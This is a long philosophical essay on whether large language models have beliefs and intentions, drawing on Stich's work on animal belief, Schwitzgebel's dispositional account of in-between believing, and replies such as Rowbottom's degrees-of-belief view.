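# Do Language Models Have Beliefs and Intentions? The Case for In-Between Answers

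## What it means to say that something believes or intends

People cite beliefs and intentions, among other states, to explain what someone does. For example, someone might take an umbrella because she believes it will rain, or buy flour because she intends to bake. Philosophers of mind disagree about what these states are and which creatures have them. Thinking about animals, small children and people with delusions led some of them to hold that the question "does it believe this?" need not have a yes-or-no answer. Philosophers now disagree about large language models too, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some hold that these systems have beliefs and intentions, some that they have neither, and some that they fall in between.

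"Belief" in this debate has its philosophical sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be true. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that we have heads or that there is a coffee mug on the desk. In ordinary talk, by contrast, "I believe that..." often signals faith or doubt.

### A beer in the fridge

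In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney gets up and walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. Her belief and her desire are both *propositional attitudes*, mental states directed at something that can be true or false, or that can be made true. The *content* of an attitude is what it is about, and we state it with a "that" clause, as in "Sydney believes *that there is beer in the fridge*". Attitude and content can vary independently, so her flatmate might doubt, hope or fear what Sydney believes. A German speaker can also believe it without knowing any English.

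The usual view is that Sydney's state is a belief, rather than a hope with the same content, because of its *functional role*, meaning the typical causes and effects that make a state the kind of state it is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the role of belief into inputs, outputs and relations to other mental states. Sydney saw the bottles when she put the milk away, and evidence of that sort typically produces beliefs. The belief, together with her wish for a beer, leads her to go to the kitchen. She also infers from it that she can skip the shop. A hope would have had few of these causes and effects.

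A hard drive is defined by what it does in a computer. It can be made of plastic or steel and can work by magnetism or by laser. If belief is also defined by what it does, then what a thing is made of does not by itself determine whether it has beliefs, and one can at least ask whether a machine has them.

Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge even when she isn't thinking about it, such as while she is asleep. This is a *standing* belief, and it becomes *occurrent* when she thinks of it and uses it.

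Beliefs and desires differ in their *direction of fit*, meaning which should change when mind and world disagree. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), as recounted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Anscombe (1998). A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the basket contains margarine. The detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper should go back for butter. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they ought to match the world, while desires and intentions are like the shopper's because the world has to change for them to succeed. So if Sydney opens the fridge and finds no beer, her belief that there was some was false and she ought to drop it, but she can keep her unsatisfied desire for a beer.

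The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different condition from one that has a war as its goal. The content is the same in both, so someone who found only that content inside the system would not know whether it was a belief or a goal.

Intention has the same direction of fit as desire, and most philosophers agree that to intend an action is, in a thin sense, to want to do it. But Sydney can want a beer all afternoon and never intend to get one, because she is driving later. On Michael Bratman's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, intentions differ from desires by involving commitment. They control conduct, tend to persist without fresh deliberation, and serve as a basis for further planning. Once Sydney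 intends to get the beer, she has settled whether to get it. She can start looking for the bottle opener, and she should not plan to take a bath at the same time.

Not everyone accepts that picture. Some philosophers take intention to be a kind of desire, others a kind of belief about what one will do or ought to do, and others a mixture (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Propositional Attitudes*). Intentions may not even have propositions as their contents, since we say that someone intends *to visit Cairo* but believes *that the earth moves*. Chalmers takes the convenient course of treating the intention to eat lunch soon as an attitude to the proposition *I eat lunch soon*, which the person can make true by eating.

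### Four things that "partly believes" can mean

People say "she sort of believes it" about different kinds of situations, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion about in-between answers.

Sydney may just be unsure. Suppose she thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. Philosophers would say she has a *credence*, a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.75 that it is open. On the standard way of measuring credence, she should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Her state of mind can still be fully formed. H. H. Price made this point in his Gifford lecture *Half-Belief*, which he published in revised form in 1964. Someone who is moderately confident that a letter will come tomorrow has one mild, steady opinion that changes when his evidence does, rather than swinging between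 belief and doubt.

High credence may not be enough for belief. A person with one ticket in a large, fair lottery might have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose. Many people feel that this person could still regard the matter as open.

Someone can also fit the pattern of a belief only partly. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel (2022) describes gradually forgetting the surname of his college roommate's best friend (say, Guericke). At college he could produce the name at will. Later he could no longer recall it easily but would have picked it out of a list, and he would have done that less and less reliably until the name was gone. For years in the middle, he would have acted in some ways like a person who believes that the man's name was Guericke and in other ways not. Schwitzgebel holds that there was no exact moment when he stopped believing it. According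 to his earlier paper *In Between* (2001), it is not quite accurate to say that people in this condition believe the thing, or to say that they fail to believe it. The dispute is mainly about such *in-between cases*.

Being unsure seems different from partly fitting a pattern, since the man with the fading name might be quite certain of it when he sees the list and unable to recall it when he does not. But this distinction is contested. *In between believing and degrees of belief*, a reply to Schwitzgebel, argues that he has not shown that degrees of belief cannot account for his examples, and that his own account has more problems than the degrees-of-belief account does.

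The person may also be in some other state that resembles belief. Price describes a man absorbed in a play who weeps and wonders whether the private secretary was the murderer after all, yet does not run out and telephone the police when the villain seizes the heroine. Price calls this "near-belief". One could equally say that the man is wholeheartedly imagining that she is in danger and does not believe it. Another state that resembles belief is *acceptance*, as when a scientist builds on a theory for the sake of research without thinking it literally true.

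Finally, the question of whether someone believes something may have no yes-or-no answer. A small child tells visitors that "Daddy is a doctor" with hardly any idea of what doctors do. Years later she understands it as an adult would. At some point in between, we could know everything about what she would say, infer and be surprised by, and still be unable to say whether she believes that her father is a doctor, because our ordinary concept of belief doesn't specify how much understanding a believer needs.

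The philosopher Robert Stalnaker reads the case differently. He thinks it best to say that at some stage the child "half" believes that her father is a doctor, because she can rule out some of the possibilities in which he is not a doctor but cannot yet rule out others. This describes the child's mind, so it is a case of partial fit. The two readings are easy to confuse because a partial fit is often the reason the concept gives no answer. But a partial fit can also leave a clear answer. A man who believes that there is a church in Nice but never acts on that belief lacks some of the usual behaviour, and he still plainly believes it.

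### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers who agree about everything Sydney does may still disagree about what it is for her to believe something. Three accounts of belief are common in the debate, and versions of all three can be stated in terms of functional role.

*Representationalism* is the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right causal role. On this view, Sydney has stored a representation with the content *there is beer in the fridge*, and when she wants a drink she retrieves it and reasons from it. Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, held that these representations are sentences in an inborn "language of thought"; others think they are more like maps. Storing a representation is not enough for belief, because people can also represent things that they only imagine or want. The representation must be available for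 drawing conclusions and deciding how to achieve goals in the way beliefs are. Philosophers sometimes say metaphorically that such a representation is in the "belief box".

*Dispositionalism* is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and (on some versions) feel in the ways we expect of someone who believes it. Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge if she would go there when she wanted one, would say yes if asked, and would be surprised to find the shelf empty. A stored representation may underlie these dispositions, but dispositionalists do not define belief by it. Schwitzgebel, who holds a version of the view, calls the expected cluster of actions, thoughts and feelings a *dispositional stereotype*. Dispositionalists disagree about whether feelings belong in it, and so about whether Sydney must feel surprised at the empty shelf or need only act surprised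 and revise her plans. This disagreement matters for language models because they may have no feelings at all.

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain and predict its behaviour. An observer who credits Sydney with a belief about beer and a desire for some can predict her trip to the kitchen without knowing any neuroscience. Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the "intentional stance". One can also take it towards a thermostat, but this is unnecessary, because anyone who knows a little about how thermostats work can predict its behaviour just as well without it. Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, started from the task of making sense of a speaker whose language is wholly unknown. Both accepted that, on this view, two incompatible interpretations of the same person may be equally good. If only one of them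 includes a certain belief, there may be no fact about whether the person "really" has it, which some find hard to accept.

### What a language model is

A large language model is an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Its basic operation is to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. A long answer takes many such rounds. While the network runs, the text produces temporary patterns of internal activity called *activations*. Chalmers suggests that the distinction between weights and activations roughly matches the one between standing and occurrent attitudes, so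 that if a network has any attitudes, the standing ones would be in its weights and the occurrent ones in its activations.

These probabilities are not obviously credences. A network may give "flat" a high probability as the next word in a speech by a flat-earther. That is a good prediction about the speech, but we can't tell from it whether the network has any opinion about the Earth's shape.

Developers first train the network on an enormous quantity of text, nudging the weights so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. Give it a question and it may produce an answer, or it may produce five more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. To get an *assistant*, developers train the base model further, on examples of good replies and by rewarding better answers over worse ones, until it responds as a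 fairly consistent character with a name and a manner. (Whether a belief would then belong to the model or to the character is a question in its own right.)

The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. This *context window* holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. The weights usually stay fixed after training, so what a user says in one conversation does not affect the next unless a program saves it and puts it back into the window.

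*Agents* are built around that kind of program. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe an early example from 2023, a simulated town called Smallville. Each resident had a file of observations in plain English. The program used a language model to pick out the important ones, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day, and this plan determined what the resident did. One resident, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited all the others and asked what activities they would like.

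The agents of 2026 leave much more to the model. It chooses which tools to use and writes a command. The surrounding program runs the command, and the model reads the result in its context window and decides what to try next. It can repeat this throughout a long job, such as building and testing software, and keep notes in files when the work no longer fits in the window. Someone looking for an agent's beliefs or intentions could therefore examine the weights, the temporary activations, the text in the window, and the notes on disk, which people can read and edit.

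## Stich on animals: why the question may have no answer

Philosophers argued about whether dogs have beliefs long before anyone asked about chatbots. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stephen Stich (1979) observed that many of them found the answer obvious but disagreed about what it was. Stich thought the question had no answer, and that learning more about dogs would not supply one. He argued each side as forcefully as he could, then asked why both seemed right.

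### The case for and the case against

The case for animal belief starts from how we explain behaviour. We explain Sydney's trip to the fridge by what she believes and wants, and Stich thinks we explain a dog's behaviour in the same way. Fido is hungry, and he believes that scratching at the door will get his master to open it and that he can then reach a bone. He infers that scratching will get him the bone, so he scratches. Stich admits that someone might one day explain dogs' behaviour without mentioning beliefs and desires. But dogs are related to us and behave like us in many ways, so he finds it hard to see how such a theory could work for dogs and not be adaptable to people. On this argument, dogs have beliefs if people do.

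The case against animal beliefs begins when we try to say what Fido believes. He watches his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. It seems natural to say he believes that a meaty bone is buried in the yard. Yet Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collar bone of a blue whale, and a plastic bone coated in flavoured soya protein might fool him. Nobody could explain the difference to him. If a person were incurably this ignorant about bones, we would not say they had beliefs about bones. The same goes for meat, yards and burying. So we cannot say what Fido believes, and it seems absurd to explain his behaviour by beliefs we cannot state.

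### Armstrong's way out

David Armstrong had noticed this problem in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973) and thought he could solve it by distinguishing two ways of reporting a belief. A *de dicto* report captures how the believer thinks of the matter, while a *de re* report only picks out what the belief is about. Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, illustrate the distinction with Lois Lane, who does not know that Clark Kent is Superman. She would deny that Clark Kent can fly, but she believes, of the man who is in fact Clark Kent, that he can.

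According to Armstrong, our reports about dogs are of the looser, *de re* kind. When we say that the dog believes his master is at the door, we mean that he has some canine concept that picks out the same man as our phrase "his master", another that picks out the door, and a third that applies to roughly the same pairs of things as our word "at". On this view, the dog's belief has an exact content, but we don't know it yet, and finding out may take "generations of work by animal psychologists".

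Stich replies that English has no such way of talking. A *de re* report lets us swap one name for another name of the same thing, but Armstrong also needs to swap one description for any other that happens to fit the same things. Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class and, by coincidence, the people who will audit it are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow, on any reading of the English sentence, that Jones believes the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity. Stich considers this objection fairly superficial because Armstrong could invent a verb that works the way he wants.

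His more serious objection is that the new verb would still presuppose an exact content for the psychologists to find. Suppose they have a complete list of the properties that set off Fido's "bone" response, P1 to Pn, covering shapes, surfaces and organic molecules. Fido responds to objects that have all of them and to nothing else. Now we put such a bone in front of him and he tenses with anticipation. We have already ruled out saying he believes "that there is a bone in front of him". Saying he believes "that there is an object in front of him which is P1 and P2 and ... Pn" is even worse, because only someone with a good knowledge of geometry and chemistry could believe that. So we could know everything about what Fido responds to and still have no sentence for what he believes.

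### Two sides of belief

Stich thinks the difficulty comes from how we assign content to anyone's beliefs. We are comfortable saying exactly what someone believes only if we can assume that they have a broad network of related beliefs much like ours. He credits a similar point to Donald Davidson, who asked whether some of the ancients really believed that the earth was flat. We think of the earth as one of several large, cool, solid bodies circling a hot star, and if someone believes none of this, it is not certain that he is thinking about the earth. Davidson required the background beliefs to be mostly true, but Stich says they have to be shared with us, because a creature that lacks most of our beliefs is as hard to describe as one whose beliefs are mostly false.

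Stich argues that our inability to say what Fido believes does not show that Fido has no beliefs. He imagines a scientist in the distant future teaching her students a theory utterly unlike anything we know. We could not state what she believes, but it would be perverse to say that she believes nothing.

Our concept of belief involves both structure, meaning a belief's functional role, and content, meaning what is believed. We expect to be able to state the content. We mostly apply the concept to people like ourselves, in whom structure and content go together, and we rarely notice that they are separate. Fido, as Stich describes him, has the structure but lacks content that we can state.

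If we call such a state a belief, then there are beliefs that nobody can report, and it is unclear how any of them could be true or false. Ordinarily, Jones's belief is true if the sentence we would use to report it is true, but we have no such sentence for Fido's. It is also hard to apply the idea of rationality to these beliefs, because good reasoning largely consists of drawing conclusions in ways that tend to lead from truths to truths, which makes no sense for beliefs that are neither true nor false.

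If we say instead that it is not a belief, then no theory that mentions beliefs can explain what dogs do. Nor can it explain all human behaviour, since there have probably been, or will be, people whose outlook is too remote from ours for us to state what they believe. Whether a state counted as a belief would depend on how similar its owner's opinions were to ours, and Stich thinks a mature science of behaviour would have no use for that distinction.

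Stich declines to choose, because the features of our everyday concept "do not come marked 'necessary' and 'contingent'". Content is one of the more central features, which is why a belief with no content we can state seems so peculiar. But it is also among the first he would remove if we were redesigning the concept for science. He ends by paraphrasing his young son's answer to the question: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

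Two people could agree on every fact about Fido and still find that the word "belief" does not settle what to call his state, as with the child who says that her daddy is a doctor. Stich does not claim that the dog has a faint or partial belief. The state that sends Fido to the right spot in the yard may guide him as firmly as any belief guides us.

Later writers have often missed this. Andrews and Radenovic list Stich among the philosophers who deny that animals have beliefs, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* cites the same paper as an argument that they do. Stich probably caused the confusion by arguing both cases in his own voice.

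### Saying roughly what a dog believes

The weakest part of Stich's argument is the claim that nothing we could discover would let us say what Fido believes. Andrews and Radenovic object that Stich sets the standard for having a concept too high. A child who can pick out the chicken bones on her plate has a concept of bone, even if she doesn't know what bones are for. They seem right about the standard, though the child has an advantage over Fido because she uses the word "bone" among people who know more than she does.

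They also describe experiments on animals' concepts. When shown a red block and a red key and asked "What's same?", Alex, an African grey parrot, could answer "color". Rhesus monkeys that had seen two aubergines go behind a screen looked longer when it lifted to show only one. This is good evidence that animals sort the world into kinds and keep track of objects. But Stich had already granted, for the sake of argument, that Fido has some concept that covers his bones. His problem was how to express that concept in English. The problem is smaller for Alex than for Fido, because Alex answered in English words and grouped things much as we do.

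It may be better not to require belief reports to be exact. In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen borrow an example from Schwitzgebel in which Davy comes home crying after his first day at school. His mother says he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy may not know that the teacher is Mexican, but her report still explains why he is crying. No two people have exactly the same background beliefs, so if ours had to match another person's perfectly, we could never say what anyone believes. Stich avoids this absurd result by asking only for substantial overlap, but Starzak and Newen point out that he then has to say how much overlap is enough.

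In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich proposes that when we say someone believes something, we mean that they are in a state *similar* to the one that would typically lead us to assert it. The states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to. Similarity comes in degrees, and the respects that matter depend on the conversation. For example, the Soviet Union was more like Canada than Cuba in a discussion of climate, but more like Cuba in a discussion of politics.

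Fido chases a squirrel, loses sight of it, and barks at the foot of an oak. The sentence "Fido believes the squirrel is up the tree" is true if we only want to explain the barking, but false if someone asks whether he could tell the squirrel from a squirrel-shaped machine, or whether he knows that squirrels are animals. Stich says that his earlier verdict did not get the matter "quite right".

This is a substantial retreat from the 1979 dilemma, which depended on our being unable to say what animals believe. By 1983 Stich thought that we often can, well enough for ordinary purposes. The question of whether Fido believes it has no answer only when nothing in the conversation indicates how close a likeness we want.

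### Degrees on the structural side

Starzak and Newen think the structural side of belief comes in degrees too. They think a state is more like a belief the less it is tied to any one behaviour and the more freely it combines with other information and with different desires. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they smell oleic acid. Once we know that an ant has registered the smell, we know more or less what it will do. But if Harry believes the sun is shining, he might go to the beach for a tan or stay indoors for fear of skin cancer, depending on what else he believes and wants.

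Many animals fall between the ant and Harry. A piping plover protects its nest by pretending to have a broken wing, luring a predator away, and then flying off. It can learn that a particular person is harmless, but once it has classed someone near the nest as a predator, the display is its only response. Rats are more flexible. In a maze with eight arms, they can learn that finding ordinary food in arm two in the morning means there will be chocolate in arm seven at midday, and they can quickly reorganise what they know when the rules change. An animal can also be more flexible about some subjects than others. Vervet monkeys have a particular escape response for each of eagles, snakes and leopards, but they use what they know about social relations in many different ways.

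Researchers can therefore measure how belief-like an animal's states are without first working out what it believes. This improves on asking for a yes or a no. But it does not show that our everyday concept of belief treats structure as the essential part. Starzak and Newen are partly recommending that we treat it that way, since they suggest setting aside some features of human belief when we compare species. Stich could accept this as the kind of change to the concept that he expected science to need. Their work is a stronger objection to his claim that we cannot describe animals' beliefs than to his claim that the ordinary concept does not settle whether animals have beliefs.

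Some philosophers still deny that animals have beliefs. In *Animal Belief*, Fellows defends Davidson, who held that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that it might be mistaken, and that this understanding requires language. Fellows concedes that this looks "resistible" at first sight, and tries to support it by arguing that to have any concept at all, a creature must be able to think about what would fall under it in merely possible situations. But animals seem able to correct their mistakes without thinking of them as mistakes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers argues that even surprise requires only a mechanism that detects a conflict between what the creature took to be true and what it now finds. Fellows agrees that it is useful to treat a dog as having beliefs, but says the same of a chess-playing computer.

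### From dogs to language models

Stich also had machines in mind, saying that "organisms or automata" might have the structure of belief while their stores of beliefs are organised quite differently from ours. We could tell that such a machine had something like beliefs but not say what they were, which is the position he thought we were in with Fido. In his 1983 chapter, he illustrates the problem with an example quoted from Jerry Fodor. A program that simulates the Six Day War and one that simulates a game of chess could, by an unlikely accident, be identical once translated into the machine's own code. Even someone who knew every step of the computation would not know whether it was simulating the war or the chess game.

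Language models seem to present the reverse of this problem. If you ask one for the capital of France, it writes "Paris". It is easy to find a sentence for what the model supposedly believes, because the model produces one in our own words. The doubt is whether anything behind the sentence functions as a belief. This comparison is an inference from Stich's distinction, which he drew decades before such models existed, but several recent papers identify much the same difficulty.

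*Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models have internal states that represent things, and asks whether those states are beliefs or something more like imaginings. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether the model has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act, which is close to Stich's own division. They argue that models meet key conditions for representation set by several philosophical theories.

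*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals. We can usually guess that an animal is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate, and experimenters can test whether it is acting for a goal. We are much less certain what drives a language model has, if any. We can also watch where Fido digs, whereas a model that only converses does little besides produce words. If it contradicts itself, there may be no other behaviour to show which of the two statements it believes.

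The difficulty is less severe for models that do more than talk. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) holds that a conversational model cannot fully take part in our talk of truth because it does not inhabit the world we share. But he also considers models that take in images, retrieve web pages and run code. If an agent reports that a file is missing and then creates it, we can compare its action with its report.

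If the structural side did turn out to be missing, Stich's 1979 paper would not settle whether a model has beliefs, because it leaves open which features of belief are essential. But in his 1983 account, similarity of causes and effects is basic, and we compare surrounding beliefs and reference only once a state already behaves passably like a belief. By that standard, a model's fluent sentences could not make up for the lack of such a state.

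## Schwitzgebel's account: belief as a partial fit with a pattern

By 1983, Stich thought that when we say what someone believes, we compare their state of mind with one of ours. Eric Schwitzgebel also treats belief as a kind of similarity, but he compares the whole person with a pattern of what we expect a believer to do, think and feel. He sketched the account in a short paper in 2001 and developed it in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002). A person can match a pattern in some respects and not in others, so the account allows in-between cases.

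### The dispositional stereotype

A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something under certain conditions. Salt is soluble because it tends to dissolve in water, and it is soluble even when dry. In the same way, Sydney can keep her belief about the beer while asleep.

For Schwitzgebel, a stereotype is a cluster of properties we tend to associate with something. Stripes and four legs belong to the stereotype of a tiger, although a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. In a *dispositional* stereotype, the properties are dispositions. For example, we expect hot-tempered people to get angry at small provocations and to cool off slowly after a fight. Schwitzgebel thinks being hot-tempered is just matching this stereotype, and that believing something is much the same.

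A belief involves three main kinds of disposition. Sydney's readiness to go to the fridge for a beer is *behavioural*. Her readiness to feel surprised if there is none is *phenomenal*, because surprise is a conscious experience. *Cognitive* dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states, for example to conclude that there is something in the fridge. Nobody could list every disposition that goes with a belief, but we don't have to learn such a list. We know roughly what to expect of someone who believes that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, even if no one has considered the idea before.

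Someone with all the dispositions in the stereotype has the belief, and someone with none lacks it. For everyone else, the more of the dispositions they have, and the more central those dispositions are, the more appropriate it is to say that they have the belief. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even silently and sincerely answering "yes" is not enough, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't really understand.

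How close the match has to be depends on why we are asking. A child studying for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620. She remembers it, but she isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to know how she will do on a quiz about dates, we can say she believes that the Pilgrims landed in 1620. If we care whether she would infer that Europeans landed there in 1620, we shouldn't say so. Schwitzgebel stresses that the child's state of mind is the same either way and only the best short description of it changes.

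The phenomenal dispositions set this account apart from behaviourism, which tried to reduce talk about minds to talk about behaviour. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but by nature cannot act on them. A behaviourist would struggle to say what their beliefs consist in, whereas Schwitzgebel can point to what they think and feel. Because the stereotype includes phenomenal dispositions, something with no experiences could match it only in part, even if its behaviour matched fully.

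### Blocked and missing dispositions

Joe has beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer any to a thirsty guest, or even to admit that he has some. We still say he believes the beer is there. The dispositions in a stereotype hold only *ceteris paribus*, or "all else being equal", and Joe's wish to keep his beer gives him what Schwitzgebel calls an excuse. He would also have an excuse if he had blacked out, or if speaking would set off a bomb. In each case he has the disposition to speak up, but something blocks it.

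Now suppose Joe understands the guest's question, doesn't want to lie and is under no pressure, but still says he has no beer. This time he lacks the disposition, and he probably doesn't realise the beer is there.

We can usually tell the two apart by how much else in the pattern fails. Once the guest has gone, stingy Joe will head for the fridge, and he may have been thinking about his beer the whole time. If Joe instead sincerely denies having any beer, he will probably also fail to look in the fridge when he is thirsty. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could turn this into a strict rule. We have to judge how much of the pattern is likely to break down and how much the exceptions matter to us. He thinks scientists do the same when they say that a river erodes the outside bank at a bend, knowing that a frozen river won't.

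Someone who can excuse any failure can defend any claim about what a person believes. So in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel suggests, roughly, that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless. That still leaves borderline cases. Suppose Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a beer. His ignorance partly excuses him for telling a guest that he has no beer, and it is unclear whether he believes there is beer in the fridge.

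### People in between

*In between believing and degrees of belief*, by Darrell Rowbottom, recounts the three examples in Schwitzgebel's 2001 paper. One is a version of the fading surname, in which the name belongs to Konstantin, a student who lived across the hall. In another, a teacher called Roshini always leaves out 1 when she lists the low prime numbers for her class, but at other times gives a definition of "prime" that includes 1. She would usually stand by the definition, but would correct it if someone pressed her. In the third, Antonio feels sure that there is a God when he is in church, or when a child is born or a friend dies, but feels just as sure in other settings that there isn't.

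Schwitzgebel argues that credences don't capture these cases, because Roshini and Antonio each have two dispositions at once, to be confident of one thing in one situation and of its opposite in another. This is different from being moderately confident.

He also thought stored representations fit the cases badly, because a representation seems to be either present or absent. A stored sentence about Konstantin's name would have had to vanish at a particular moment, which seems odd. By 2010 he had softened this criticism, blaming the metaphor of a "belief box" rather than representationalism itself. A representation might play only some of a belief's roles, in which case a representationalist could also say that the person is in between.

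The 2002 paper describes in more detail the case of Ellen, who is twenty and studied Spanish for four years at school. She will readily agree that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she has also met words such as "anarquista", which is masculine when the anarchist is a man, and she uses them correctly. The table lists some of what we would expect of someone who believed the rule. The last two rows add details to Schwitzgebel's example.

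| What we expect of a believer | What Ellen would do | Disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when someone states the rule | Agrees, and means it | Present |
| Defends the rule in a debate | Would take that side | Present, unless an exception comes to mind |
| Treats "anarquista" as feminine, even for a man | Uses the masculine | Absent |
| Stands by the rule on thinking of "anarquista" | Gives it up | Absent |
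| Feels surprised to hear "el anarquista" | Notices nothing odd | Absent |
| States the rule when a teacher asks for it | Keeps quiet, because this teacher mocks students | Blocked, so it doesn't count against her |

We can say that Ellen believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but we should say that she doesn't if we want to know whether she will embarrass herself in Madrid. Schwitzgebel thinks that the most careful answer is to describe the mixture, as the table does. Once we have done that, he thinks, there is nothing left to find out about what she "really" believes. This is a stronger claim than that we can't tell, because he argues that neither answer would be right even if we knew everything about Ellen.

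In-between cases differ in their causes and in how much is wrong with them. We would call Ellen a little confused, because she has failed to draw an obvious conclusion from what she knows. But we would find nothing odd about a driver who knows exactly when to turn the wheel to get into her driveway and can't put it into words.

Schwitzgebel has since said that this raises a problem for his comparison with personality. It isn't irrational to be extraverted in some ways and introverted in others, but it is irrational to treat the Earth as the third planet from the Sun on some days and the fourth on others for no reason. Schwitzgebel replied that a sufficiently arbitrary personality would be strange too, such as that of a man who likes the thought of parties only when the wall beside him is beige. He also suggested that beliefs are useful because they track the world and guide what we do, which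 scattered dispositions can't do. He was not sure that these replies were enough. The second seems better, but it relies on what beliefs are good for, which is not part of the idea of matching a stereotype.

### Saying one thing and living another

The 2010 paper is about people who sincerely say one thing but otherwise behave as if they thought something else. One example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence. She is convinced that all races are equally intelligent and argues for this passionately. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a good point than when a white student does, and this affects her grading. When she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be persuaded that a black applicant is clever than she would for a white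 applicant. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He sees at once that he will need another route, but the next two mornings he drives to the bridge anyway. He also forgets to leave home earlier and doesn't realise that the new route would take him past the dry cleaners.

Schwitzgebel holds that Juliet and Ben are both in between, but Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet simply believes in equality, because beliefs belong to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls automatic responses such as Juliet's surprise *aliefs*, and thinks that they change with habit rather than with evidence. Schwitzgebel finds this division too neat. Habits do respond to evidence, since if you start parking somewhere new, you may soon walk that way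 without thinking about it. And many liberals would be slow to give up their view of race even if they saw good evidence against it. Juliet also makes conscious judgments on both sides, first that the races are equal and then that this particular student isn't very bright.

David Hunter takes nearly the opposite view. He would say that Juliet believes what her everyday conduct reflects but is "alienated" from that belief, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish he didn't. This leaves out what she would argue for and how she weighs the evidence. Brie Gertler seems to think that people like Juliet hold both beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks this is confusing unless we add that Juliet is egalitarian in some respects and not in others, which is already his own answer.

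Gendler describes a man who trembles on a glass floor high in the air. Schwitzgebel agrees that this man fully believes the floor will hold him, because his fear affects only a few of his reactions and he arguably has an excuse for it. Juliet's bias, by contrast, affects many of her expectations, inferences and decisions. This distinction is reasonable, and it means Schwitzgebel doesn't have to call every reluctant or nervous believer an in-between case.

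Ben is a less convincing example than Juliet. His wife might say to him, "You know the bridge is closed", and most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it. Schwitzgebel accepts that Ben knows it all along and denies that knowledge requires full belief. He thinks that knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency, and Ben has the capacity to act on the closure without much tendency to do so. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2011), Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel present five cases of this kind, along with evidence that other people share their intuitions. But one could also say that Ben believes the bridge is closed and keeps failing to call it to mind. No similar explanation works for Juliet, who can misjudge a student even with her principles firmly in mind.

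### Would degrees of belief do the same work?

Rowbottom thinks that Schwitzgebel's examples fail to establish in-between states, though he doesn't deny that there could be such states, and that credences could explain them anyway. He suggests that Schwitzgebel may have lost his memory of Konstantin's name, and that Roshini simply has inconsistent beliefs, as even brilliant people do. He also points out that Schwitzgebel might have been unable to recall the name in college if he had been blind drunk. If failing to recall something in some situations puts a person in between, then every belief is in between. The idea of an excuse answers this objection, because drink blocks a disposition that the person still has.

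Schwitzgebel's account also deals with Rowbottom's prankster. Gilbert Ryle, whose work inspired it, wrote in 1949 that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin is prone to skate warily, to shudder and to warn other skaters. The prankster skates warily but warns no one, because he would love to see somebody fall in. He is clearly certain that the ice is thin. Schwitzgebel can agree, because his account can treat the man's malice as an excuse for keeping quiet.

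Rowbottom proposes that credences depend on background information. If D(p, B) is someone's degree of belief in p given information B, she can consistently have D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B₁) = 1, where B₁ is different information. For example, she may be certain that a shop is closed if today is Sunday and certain that it is open if today is Monday. She will then say opposite things on different days without being in an in-between state of belief about anything.

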